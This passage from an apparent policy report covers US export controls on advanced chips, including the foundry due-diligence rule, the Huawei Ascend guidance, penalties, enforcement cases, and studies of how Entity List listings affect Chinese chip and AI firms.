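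| The foundry's own count | The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed to designers in many countries |
| A trusted packager's count | A packaging firm on BIS's list attests to the same thing | Closed to the same designers |

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Boeing and Tesla. The list of trusted packagers had 24. The End-User Review Committee, which runs the Entity List, decides on additions to both. It looks at a company's compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. A designer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS thought such a company could come under heavy pressure to give the foundry false information.

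Authorised status is meant to be temporary. Until 13 April 2026, any designer that met the conditions had it. After that date, a designer must also apply for approval, and its authorised status runs out 180 days after it applies. A small company with a slow application could lose its status while waiting for an answer. Every three months, the foundry must report to BIS what it made for these customers and how much. It must also send a questionnaire that covers, among other things, whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

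The transistor count is an estimate, so the foundry does not need the design:

**Transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process allows × area of the die in square millimetres**

The foundry or packager adds up the transistor counts for every die in the package. If a process allows 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion, which is over the limit, so the presumption still applies. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit later rises to 35 billion and then to 40 billion, which allows for growth in the transistor counts of ordinary chips.

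This rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer. If it had taken the dies to a packaging firm that BIS did not trust, TSMC would have had no acceptable count of the transistors in the finished product, and would have needed a licence even if it believed everything Sophgo said. The rule is blunt, but it removes the need to catch a customer lying, which is the step that failed with Sophgo.

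### Eighteen months of doubt about the rule

Four months after the foundry rule took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS seems not to have considered whether the presumption that a chip is an AI chip would still matter, since it matters only if AI chips need a licence.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to Kessler on 17 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the foundry rule did not itself require a licence and relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. By dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, she argued, BIS had accidentally disabled the foundry rule, so a foundry could again make advanced chips for an unvetted middleman in Singapore or Malaysia.

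The text of the foundry rule supports Warren. In explaining the rule's broader licence requirement, BIS cites the paragraph of § 742.6 where the AI Diffusion Rule had put its worldwide requirement two days earlier. But the gap was narrower than Warren's letter suggests. BIS maintained that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world, and Kessler testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal. However, the foundry no longer had to assume the worst about a customer that did not appear to be Chinese, and a well-disguised front company would not appear to be.

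BIS had several chances to settle the question. On 8 June a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). On 17 June BIS published answers to exporters that left out the foundry rule. Warren noticed that BIS had renamed the file, which originally had a name beginning with "fdd-faqs". FDD is the usual abbreviation for foundry due diligence, so the original name suggests that somebody at BIS had planned to address the subject.

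Moolenaar raised the same issue in August, in a much friendlier letter. He wrote that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule, as far as the committee knew, and that many in the industry already read it as still in force. If so, the practical damage was small. But he also worried that a foundry could use the confusion as a defence in a later enforcement case. That risk remains for any chip shipped between May 2025 and November 2026.

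### Fewer ways out after November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 ended most of this uncertainty and made the presumption much harder to overcome. A foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count to overcome it if the designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent headquartered in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or any of the five countries, including Singapore, that the rule lists as diversion risks. According to the Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, officials made the change because they feared that Chinese investors would set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each piece stayed under the transistor limit, and order the pieces from foundries in Korea or Taiwan.

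A designer in Singapore with no Chinese owner has to apply to BIS for approval. A Chinese designer cannot apply, and the transistor counts were the only evidence a foundry could use for its chips. So a foundry now needs a licence to send a Chinese customer any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below, even one for a television.

TSMC reportedly reacted by pausing shipments to Chinese designers. Morales (2026) describes the 16- and 14-nanometre processes as a decade old and lists phones, televisions and cars among the products at risk. 이 expects trouble for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms too. Six of the 24 trusted packagers are Korean, and small chip designers without approved status had been their natural customers for this kind of certificate.

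BIS says that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. That is a reasonable aim when a chip designer's ownership is unclear. It is a less convincing reason to reject TSMC's own transistor count for a small phone chip that TSMC also packaged, because the customer cannot fake that count. BIS could have kept accepting such counts for small chips and required a licence only above some lower number of transistors.

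The rule may also have left a gap on the buyer's side. BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement, so if a front company in Germany hid its Chinese parent, its location would not trigger the need for a licence. The foundry would have to discover the parent, and the presumption about the chip would not help it do so.

### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

The foundry rule deals with chips before anyone ships them. On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on advanced Chinese processors that already existed, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

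BIS had not traced each chip. It reasoned from what is generally true of such chips:

1. The processors are fast enough to fall under 3A090.
2. Someone almost certainly designed them with American software, or made them on machines based on American technology, or both.
3. They are therefore probably subject to the EAR, and someone probably needed a licence to send the design to a factory or to deliver the finished chips to Huawei.
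4. If nobody had that licence, the chips are the product of a violation.

The last step applies General Prohibition 10, which bars people from selling, buying, storing, transporting, financing, servicing or using an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A data-centre company in Malaysia that bought Ascend processors from Huawei could therefore break US law by switching them on, although neither company is American. Under the guidance, possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart, so TechInsights can continue its chip analysis.

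The guidance also makes it harder for buyers to claim ignorance. Before 13 May 2025, a buyer in Malaysia might not have known how Huawei got its chips made. After that date, BIS could argue that any buyer who had read the news was aware of a high probability that the chips were illegal.

The guidance's reasoning is strong for the 910B, because an independent firm found a TSMC die in one. For later chips, it relies on the claim that no factory can make such a processor without equipment based on US technology. BIS had made a similar presumption about chips inside chipmaking machines. The claim was very likely true for advanced processors in 2025, but it will become weaker as Chinese toolmakers improve. The guidance is also almost impossible to enforce inside China, where most Ascend chips are. It was aimed mainly at companies elsewhere that were considering buying the chips, and at the banks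 and cloud companies that might have helped them.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, which went further than the legal guidance. It soon replaced this statement with a milder one about alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The second version was more accurate, because the guidance had referred to likely violations from the start and did not change.

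China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. It then warned that anyone who carried out the US measure or helped to do so might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore break US law by using an Ascend chip, or Chinese law by refusing to use one in order to comply with the US measure.

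### Penalties

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $374,474 (as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For large chip sales, the greater amount is twice the transaction's value. In a criminal case, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation and imprison an individual for up to 20 years.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR. Such an order can do more damage than a fine. In April 2018 BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecom equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement, and within weeks ZTE said its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A denial order against TSMC is hard to imagine because Nvidia and Apple would lose the factory that makes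 their chips, so a fine is the only credible threat against TSMC.

Companies that report their own violations pay less. BIS's guidelines, which it revised in September 2024, set these starting points:

| | Company reported the violation itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

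For an egregious $100 million sale, for instance, the maximum penalty is $200 million, and reporting the violation first would lower the starting point to $100 million. BIS can then adjust the amount for factors such as cooperation and a good compliance programme.

### Decided cases

The cases below all involved sales to Chinese companies or institutions on the Entity List.

| Company | What it sold and to whom | Value | Rule broken | Penalty | Foreign-made goods? |
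|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard disk drives to Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | Direct product rule for footnote 1 | $300 million | Yes |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers to SJ Semiconductor, an affiliate of SMIC | $17 million | Entity List | $500,000 | No |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design hardware and software to a Chinese military university, through a customer using another name | About $45 million | Entity List | Over $140 million, with a guilty plea | No |
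| Applied Materials, 2026 | Ion implanters to SMIC, through Korea | About $126 million | Entity List | $252 million | Partly: American equipment, with assembly finished in Korea |
| Bosch, 2026 | Goods and software to Huawei | $72 million | Export rules on sales to Huawei | $36 million | Probably |

The case against Seagate was the first large one under a direct product rule. BIS widened the footnote 1 rule in August 2020, and Seagate went on selling drives to Huawei for about a year, while its two main competitors stopped. Seagate said it had believed it was complying. The dispute shows that much can depend on whether a piece of equipment in a foreign factory counts as essential to the product, which is one step in the technology test. Seagate agreed to pay in instalments over five years, and BIS imposed a suspended denial order that it could activate if Seagate broke the terms. The penalty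 was about 27 percent of the value of the sales, and the law allowed up to 200 percent.

Applied Materials, by contrast, paid the full 200 percent. The company began building the machines in Massachusetts and sent them to its Korean subsidiary, which completed them and shipped them to SMIC. The government did not need the direct product rules for this case, because sending an American machine through a Korean factory does not by itself take it outside US law. But the case involves the same temptation to treat an export as foreign because it leaves from a foreign port.

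Bosch settled in June 2026 over sales that Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, dates to between 2020 and 2024. Bosch is German, and the sales began in the year that BIS extended its rules to foreign-made goods for Huawei, so that extension probably covered at least some of the products. The penalty was half the value of the sales, the maximum in the guidelines for an ordinary case that a company reports itself. According to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*, Bosch was also the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, after it cooperated and agreed to pay.

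GlobalFoundries, which had reported its own mistake, did even better and paid about 3 percent of the value of the wafers. These cases give companies a strong reason to confess early. Outsiders can learn less from them about the direct product rules, because only Seagate's penalty was clearly based on one. A settlement with TSMC would be far more informative, because it would be the first big penalty for making chips rather than selling finished equipment, and it might show how much a foundry has to find out about its customers.

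The rules have changed companies' behavior even though there have been few cases. TSMC gave up Huawei's business in 2020 without having been penalized, and it paused shipments within days of the November 2026 rule. Large companies with many American customers tend to comply before they complain. The cases also leave out traders who buy a few hundred servers and disappear, whom fines are least likely to deter.

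### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

Prosecutors have been pursuing some of those traders. In November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) stated in their joint account of the Megaspeed investigation that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six separate investigations. The charges, which concern the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, are not convictions, but they suggest that smuggling has become a large business.

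The two departments also claimed that monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration. They cannot have been comparing totals, because eighteen times Seagate's $300 million penalty alone is $5.4 billion, and Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch together paid less than $430 million. The departments may have compared average penalties or chosen particular years, but they gave no method. It is fair to say that penalties have become heavier, but the eighteen-fold figure is not worth repeating without an explanation.

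Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and $235 million for 2026, although the administration had asked for about $303 million for 2026. Each year's budget covers the whole agency, including rule-writing and licensing as well as enforcement, and is smaller than the amount Applied Materials paid in one settlement.

The shortage is worst abroad. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called BIS's enforcement inadequate. They found that it had only 11 export control officers overseas to carry out end-use checks, and that its budget had barely grown since 2010 after inflation. They also criticised BIS for relying too much on companies to police themselves. BIS's next big step, the foundry rule, gave companies even more of the policing to do, though it is difficult to see what else BIS could have done with 11 officers.

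More officers would help, but end-use checks have limits. In China, American officials need the Commerce Ministry's agreement before they can visit a buyer. Elsewhere, they can count the servers in a building, but the owner can move them after the visit. Checks also tend to come late. BIS, for example, did not inspect Megaspeed until the year after its investigation began.

Both parties in Congress want BIS to have more staff. In his letter, Moolenaar called Kessler's plans to expand enforcement "necessary and welcome" and asked whether BIS had found any chips that were diverted while the foundry rule's status was in doubt. The committee wanted a briefing on that by 31 August 2026.

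## What listings and the wider rules have done to Chinese chip and AI firms

A Chinese chip company can lose foreign suppliers because BIS put it on the Entity List, because its entry has a footnote, or because BIS controls a product for every buyer in China. Measuring each effect requires a different comparison.

| Restriction | What the company loses | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Goods already subject to the EAR | Similar Chinese companies that BIS did not list |
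| Footnote | Foreign-made goods that depend on US technology | The same company before and after BIS added the footnote |
| Country-wide controls | AI chips, advanced memory and certain chipmaking machines | China and other countries |

BIS has often imposed these restrictions together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The October 2022 package, for example, contained both footnote 4 and the country-wide controls on AI chips, and BIS later added Sophgo to the Entity List and applied footnote 4 to it on the same day. Most statistical studies compare listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones, but both groups face the country-wide controls, so the comparison misses those controls' effect on the industry as a whole.

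BIS also tends to list companies in industries that Beijing considers strategic, and these companies may receive more state money for the same reason. If a company spends more on research after its listing, the cause could be the listing, a new subsidy or both.

### American and allied suppliers

The most detailed study of the American sellers comes from economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched the Chinese names added to the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List to a database of business relationships. They compared American suppliers of the listed companies with similar-sized American exporters to China in the same industry that had no listed customers.

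In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Over the next three years, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. Banks lent them less and charged them more, but the suppliers did not noticeably cut investment.

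The $130 billion measures what investors expected to lose, and share prices can recover. For the yearly results, the economists dropped 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Dropping them makes a large effect more likely to appear, although the economists report similar, less precise results with those cases included.

The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and started at least 60 percent fewer new ones in China. The suppliers did not replace the lost business with customers in the United States or allied countries. Because unlisted Chinese companies also lose suppliers, studies that use them as a comparison group may understate the damage to listed companies.

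Listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. That number does not measure quality, because a company that replaces an American etching machine with a worse Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers.

Existing suppliers from outside the United States sold more after a listing, especially those in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, which sold machines to listed Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports. Their data mostly predate the rules of October 2022 and December 2024, which shifted some of the cost to allied companies such as Korea's memory makers.

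Country-wide controls can also cost a single supplier a lot of money. Nvidia's sales of the H20, a slower AI chip it designed for China, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But its data-centre computing revenue was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Nvidia had other customers waiting, unlike most of the suppliers in the Federal Reserve study.

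In the longer term, lost sales could leave American companies with less money for research. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy institute, modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market and concluded that it would reduce American chipmakers' research spending and employment. Commerce has since approved large sales of AI chips to China, so current policy is much less restrictive than the scenario ITIF modelled.

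### How much listed companies shrank

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looks at the buyers. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found enough financial data between 2012 and 2024 for 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List. They compared these companies with unlisted ones in the same industries, giving more weight to the unlisted companies that were most like the listed ones before they were listed.

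On average, a listing reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent, its total assets by 36 percent and its workforce by 33 percent. The effect on revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent after five years, although only companies that BIS listed before 2020 had five years of data. The economists found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts. They concluded that a listing makes companies smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

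The sample included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that collapsed immediately would be missing. The companies were also fairly small, averaging about 640 employees before listing, so the results are weak evidence about a company as large as Huawei.

A 58 percent fall in revenue is surprisingly large for a restriction on what a company can buy rather than sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies may have made worse products, failed to fill orders or frightened off customers. The researchers could not tell whether listed companies had moved business to new affiliates, though Kharon found that some did. If a listed company gives a product line to an unlisted sister company, its own revenue falls even though the group may sell as much as before. The 58 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the damage to whole corporate groups.

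### Research and patents

Studies disagree about whether companies do more or less research after they are listed. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) is a study by three World Bank economists and a colleague at the International Finance Corporation. It compared companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. The listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality.

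The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without those ties filed more patents overall. This suggests that a listing harms research mainly by breaking up collaborations, which may matter more to inventors than losing a particular part.

Other researchers report different results:

- **A short-run fall.** Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied companies on Chinese stock exchanges from 2010 to 2017 and attributed the fall to lower-quality imports.
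- **No increase.** Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed and unlisted companies from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing raised neither research spending nor its share of revenue.
- **A rise in research and patents.** *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022.
- **A 16.58 percent rise in research intensity the following year.** *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* attributes this partly to government subsidies.

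Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise simply because revenue has fallen. If spending stays the same, a fall in revenue of about 14 percent would produce the 16.58 percent increase. Patent counts can mislead too. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that decoupling led Chinese companies to patent more but earn less, as they spent money reinventing things they could previously have bought.

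The best evidence that US controls can increase Chinese innovation comes from restrictions on products rather than on listed companies. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods that could have military uses. It had proposed 77 product categories but dropped 18 before issuing the final rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

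The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 percent, and its imports of them from all countries fell by 55 percent. Its research spending rose by 49.1 percent and its patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, related patent applications more than quadrupled.

This design is better than comparing listed and unlisted companies, because BIS was choosing products, not the companies that worried it most. It is imperfect, since BIS dropped the 18 categories partly because they had less military value. The result may also be consistent with the World Bank study. An importer that could no longer buy an American component in 2007 could still work with American inventors and buy other American goods, but a listing makes both much harder.

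The effects of export controls are not always so clear in trade data. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues compared changes in US exports of controlled products to China and to other countries between 2017 and 2021, and found no evidence of the effect they expected. Their data end before BIS introduced country-wide chip controls in October 2022.

### Huawei before and after footnote 1

Huawei is the best case for distinguishing the effects of a listing from those of a footnote. BIS listed it in May 2019, but TSMC kept supplying its chips until footnote 1 stopped the shipments in September 2020. Huawei's revenue rose by 19 percent in 2019 and 4 percent in 2020, then fell by 29 percent in 2021.

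The listing itself did some damage. Google could no longer provide its services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system, as Cao and colleagues describe. But Huawei's sales collapsed only after it lost its foreign-made chips. Some of the fall reflects the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor largely because of the restrictions, so at least part of that loss should be counted among their effects.

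In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. Huawei's revenue in 2024 was about 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 level of 891 billion. Footnote 1 therefore set Huawei's growth back several years but did not force it out of the phone business.

Huawei's AI chips relied more on foreign parts than its phone processor did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025. The chip contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix. TSMC had made dies for Sophgo that were later found in Huawei processors, so much of Huawei's apparent progress in AI chips depended on a gap in enforcement.

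The Ascend 950, the main model for 2026, relies much more on SMIC. Huawei reduced its two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because SMIC would have spoiled too many large ones, since a defect ruins more silicon when the die is bigger. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but puts its speed in 8-bit arithmetic at only about half that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The older 910C has about 0.76 of an H100's performance on the measure Epoch uses to compare total computing power. Losing TSMC seems to have set Huawei back even as its production grew.

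### Sugon, Inspur and the companies that replaced them

BIS listed the server maker Sugon in June 2019. Within months, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Nettrix had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers and had American partners. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

Inspur did not need a successor, because its main server subsidiary stayed off the list until the same month. The subsidiary's revenue fell about 5 percent in 2023, then rose 74 percent in 2024 as Chinese technology companies bought more servers.

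A statistical study can go wrong if the researcher treats Sugon and Nettrix as unrelated. The researcher will then count any orders Sugon loses to Nettrix as an effect of the listing, although much of the work may have continued with some of the same people. If Nettrix is also in the comparison group, its growth will make Sugon's decline look even worse.

### Zhipu

Zhipu is the clearest example of a listing with little visible effect. A year after BIS listed it without a footnote, Zhipu went public in Hong Kong, and it kept releasing language models in its GLM series. By September 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) had named GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

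A language-model developer mostly needs skilled people, data and computing power. The country-wide controls already restricted the fastest chips for every Chinese buyer, so the listing took away little that Zhipu could otherwise have bought. Zhipu could also rent computing power abroad, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026. It might have done better without the listing, but nobody has a good way to measure that. Its success is evidence that a listing alone does little to stop a model developer, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the chip controls, which may have slowed both Zhipu and its Chinese competitors.

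### Chinese chip production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch compares the totals in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power on paper. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, a gap of roughly 25 times (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

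Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. The estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Expected units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from Samsung that Huawei had stockpiled, and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

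About a third of these chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Footnote 1 already restricted sales of foreign memory to Huawei, so Huawei probably got much of its HBM stockpile through other companies, which could buy HBM freely until BIS restricted it for all of China in December 2024. The country-wide control seems to have stopped this indirect supply, apart from smuggling.

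SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Dutch export controls matter as much as American ones in blocking those purchases. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for the machines until after 2030.

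Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips. One of its systems joins 384, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72. The gap is also smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips can move about the same amount of data per dollar. Data movement often limits how fast a trained model can answer questions, so Huawei is more competitive for that task than the raw comparison suggests.

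Some supporters of the controls overstate Huawei's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. By Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's output that year. No increase close to that size is likely, so the case for the controls does not depend on the claim.

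### The computing power Chinese companies can use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the computers inside could use, and judged which chips were there from estimates of Huawei's sales.

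Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate's 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects another building to bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026, and a further one to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

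Horinger alone is a limited guide to China as a whole. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese centres that may be as large or slightly larger, and a company can spread its work across several sites. But China does not seem to be short of buildings, and chips are a much tighter limit. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, over 40 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. Huawei, by contrast, makes less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

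Chinese companies also use a lot of computing power outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that they can reach about one million H100-equivalents through foreign cloud services in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. It forecasts growth to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but the forecast dates from October 2026, before BIS restricted such rentals.

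Chinese firms' use of computing capacity abroad makes it hard to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese AI models. A Chinese model could be strong because Chinese chips are good enough, because its developer used American chips in Malaysia, or because its engineers got more out of fewer chips.

### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published some of the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The software was already serving large numbers of users. This is better evidence of how well the chips work than a laboratory test, because a service with paying customers has to be fast and reliable at a reasonable cost.

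*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报, 2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for requests averaging 98,400 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The system could reuse earlier work for 97.2 percent of the input, so it had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. The short wait therefore reflects this reuse as well as the chips' speed.

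DeepSeek was using the chips for inference, or running a finished model. Training a new model is harder, and Huawei's weaker software is a particular handicap for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some training runs have begun to use Chinese chips.

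Even if Ascend chips were useful only for inference, they would weaken the controls. A researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute told Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) that moving inference to domestic chips could free more advanced ones for developing new models. For example, a company with 10,000 Nvidia chips and enough Ascends to serve its customers can use all the Nvidia chips for training.

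### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to make what it used to buy, and there is good evidence of this for individual products. Chinese companies did more research after losing access to American goods in 2007, and their local suppliers moved into the restricted technologies. Listed companies have replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Han and colleagues found that US sanctions hurt the targeted companies and the users of their technology, but that companies further up the supply chain became more productive and inventive.

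A common counterargument is that Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency. In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national fund to invest in chip companies, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for replacing many imported components with domestic ones. Using patent data, Han and colleagues found that China's technological dependence on the United States grew in the 2000s and shrank in the 2010s, which suggests the shift began before BIS listed Huawei in 2019. Hugging Face also says China began working on its own chips years before the AI boom.

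*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), which covers patents granted up to 2023, finds that inventors in the two countries still build on each other's work, with no sign of a general decoupling.

Beijing's plans are good evidence against the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, but the controls may still have sped it up. A government can pay a company to develop an etching machine, but it is harder to make a chip factory risk its production on that machine when a better American one is available. The controls removed that alternative. In the 2007 case, Liu and colleagues found that the increase in research came mainly from companies the state did not own, which suggests that businesses were reacting to lost supplies as well as following official plans.

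The controls have therefore probably sped up the switch to Chinese products, especially those that Chinese suppliers were already close to making. HBM and advanced lithography are much harder to replace. Huawei still needed foreign memory for about a third of its AI chips in 2026, almost two years after BIS restricted HBM and twelve years after Beijing created its chip fund.

Selling China more chips would not necessarily end its domestic chip programme. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Those sales would give Chinese developers the computing power immediately and take some customers from Huawei, but Beijing could keep funding domestic chips despite the lost orders.

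## Foreign objections and China's countermeasures

BIS can require a licence when a Taiwanese foundry sells a chip to a company in Shenzhen, even though neither company is American and the chip may never enter the United States. China has objected to this for years, and in October 2025 it announced rules for foreign-made goods that closely resembled the American ones.

### When a state may regulate a foreign sale

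Customary international law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, limits a state's power to make rules for conduct abroad. The state must have a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, lists six traditional grounds, four of which could matter for chip sales:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, including what leaves them.
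- **Nationality.** It may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere in the world.
- **Effects.** It may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home.
- **Protection.** It may regulate certain conduct abroad that threatens its security, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency.

The other two are harm to a state's own citizens and crimes of universal concern, such as piracy.

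Much of US export law on chips passes this test easily. The US has territorial jurisdiction over a shipment from California to a listed company, so Dodge, an American law professor, considers the Entity List itself lawful. Jurisdiction based on nationality lets the US regulate Nvidia's sales of chips that TSMC made for it in Taiwan, as well as the work of American engineers in Chinese chip factories. In February 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a report attacking American "long-arm jurisdiction". The ministry objected to the Entity List but did not mention the direct product rules, which Dodge thinks were the better target.

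US jurisdiction is harder to justify over a sale between two foreign companies. Among the rules that cover such sales, the territorial argument is strongest for the de minimis rule, because the American parts were once in the United States and BIS could set conditions before they left. That argument is reasonable for a server that is one-third American by value, but much weaker for a machine worth millions of dollars that BIS covers because of one American controller chip.

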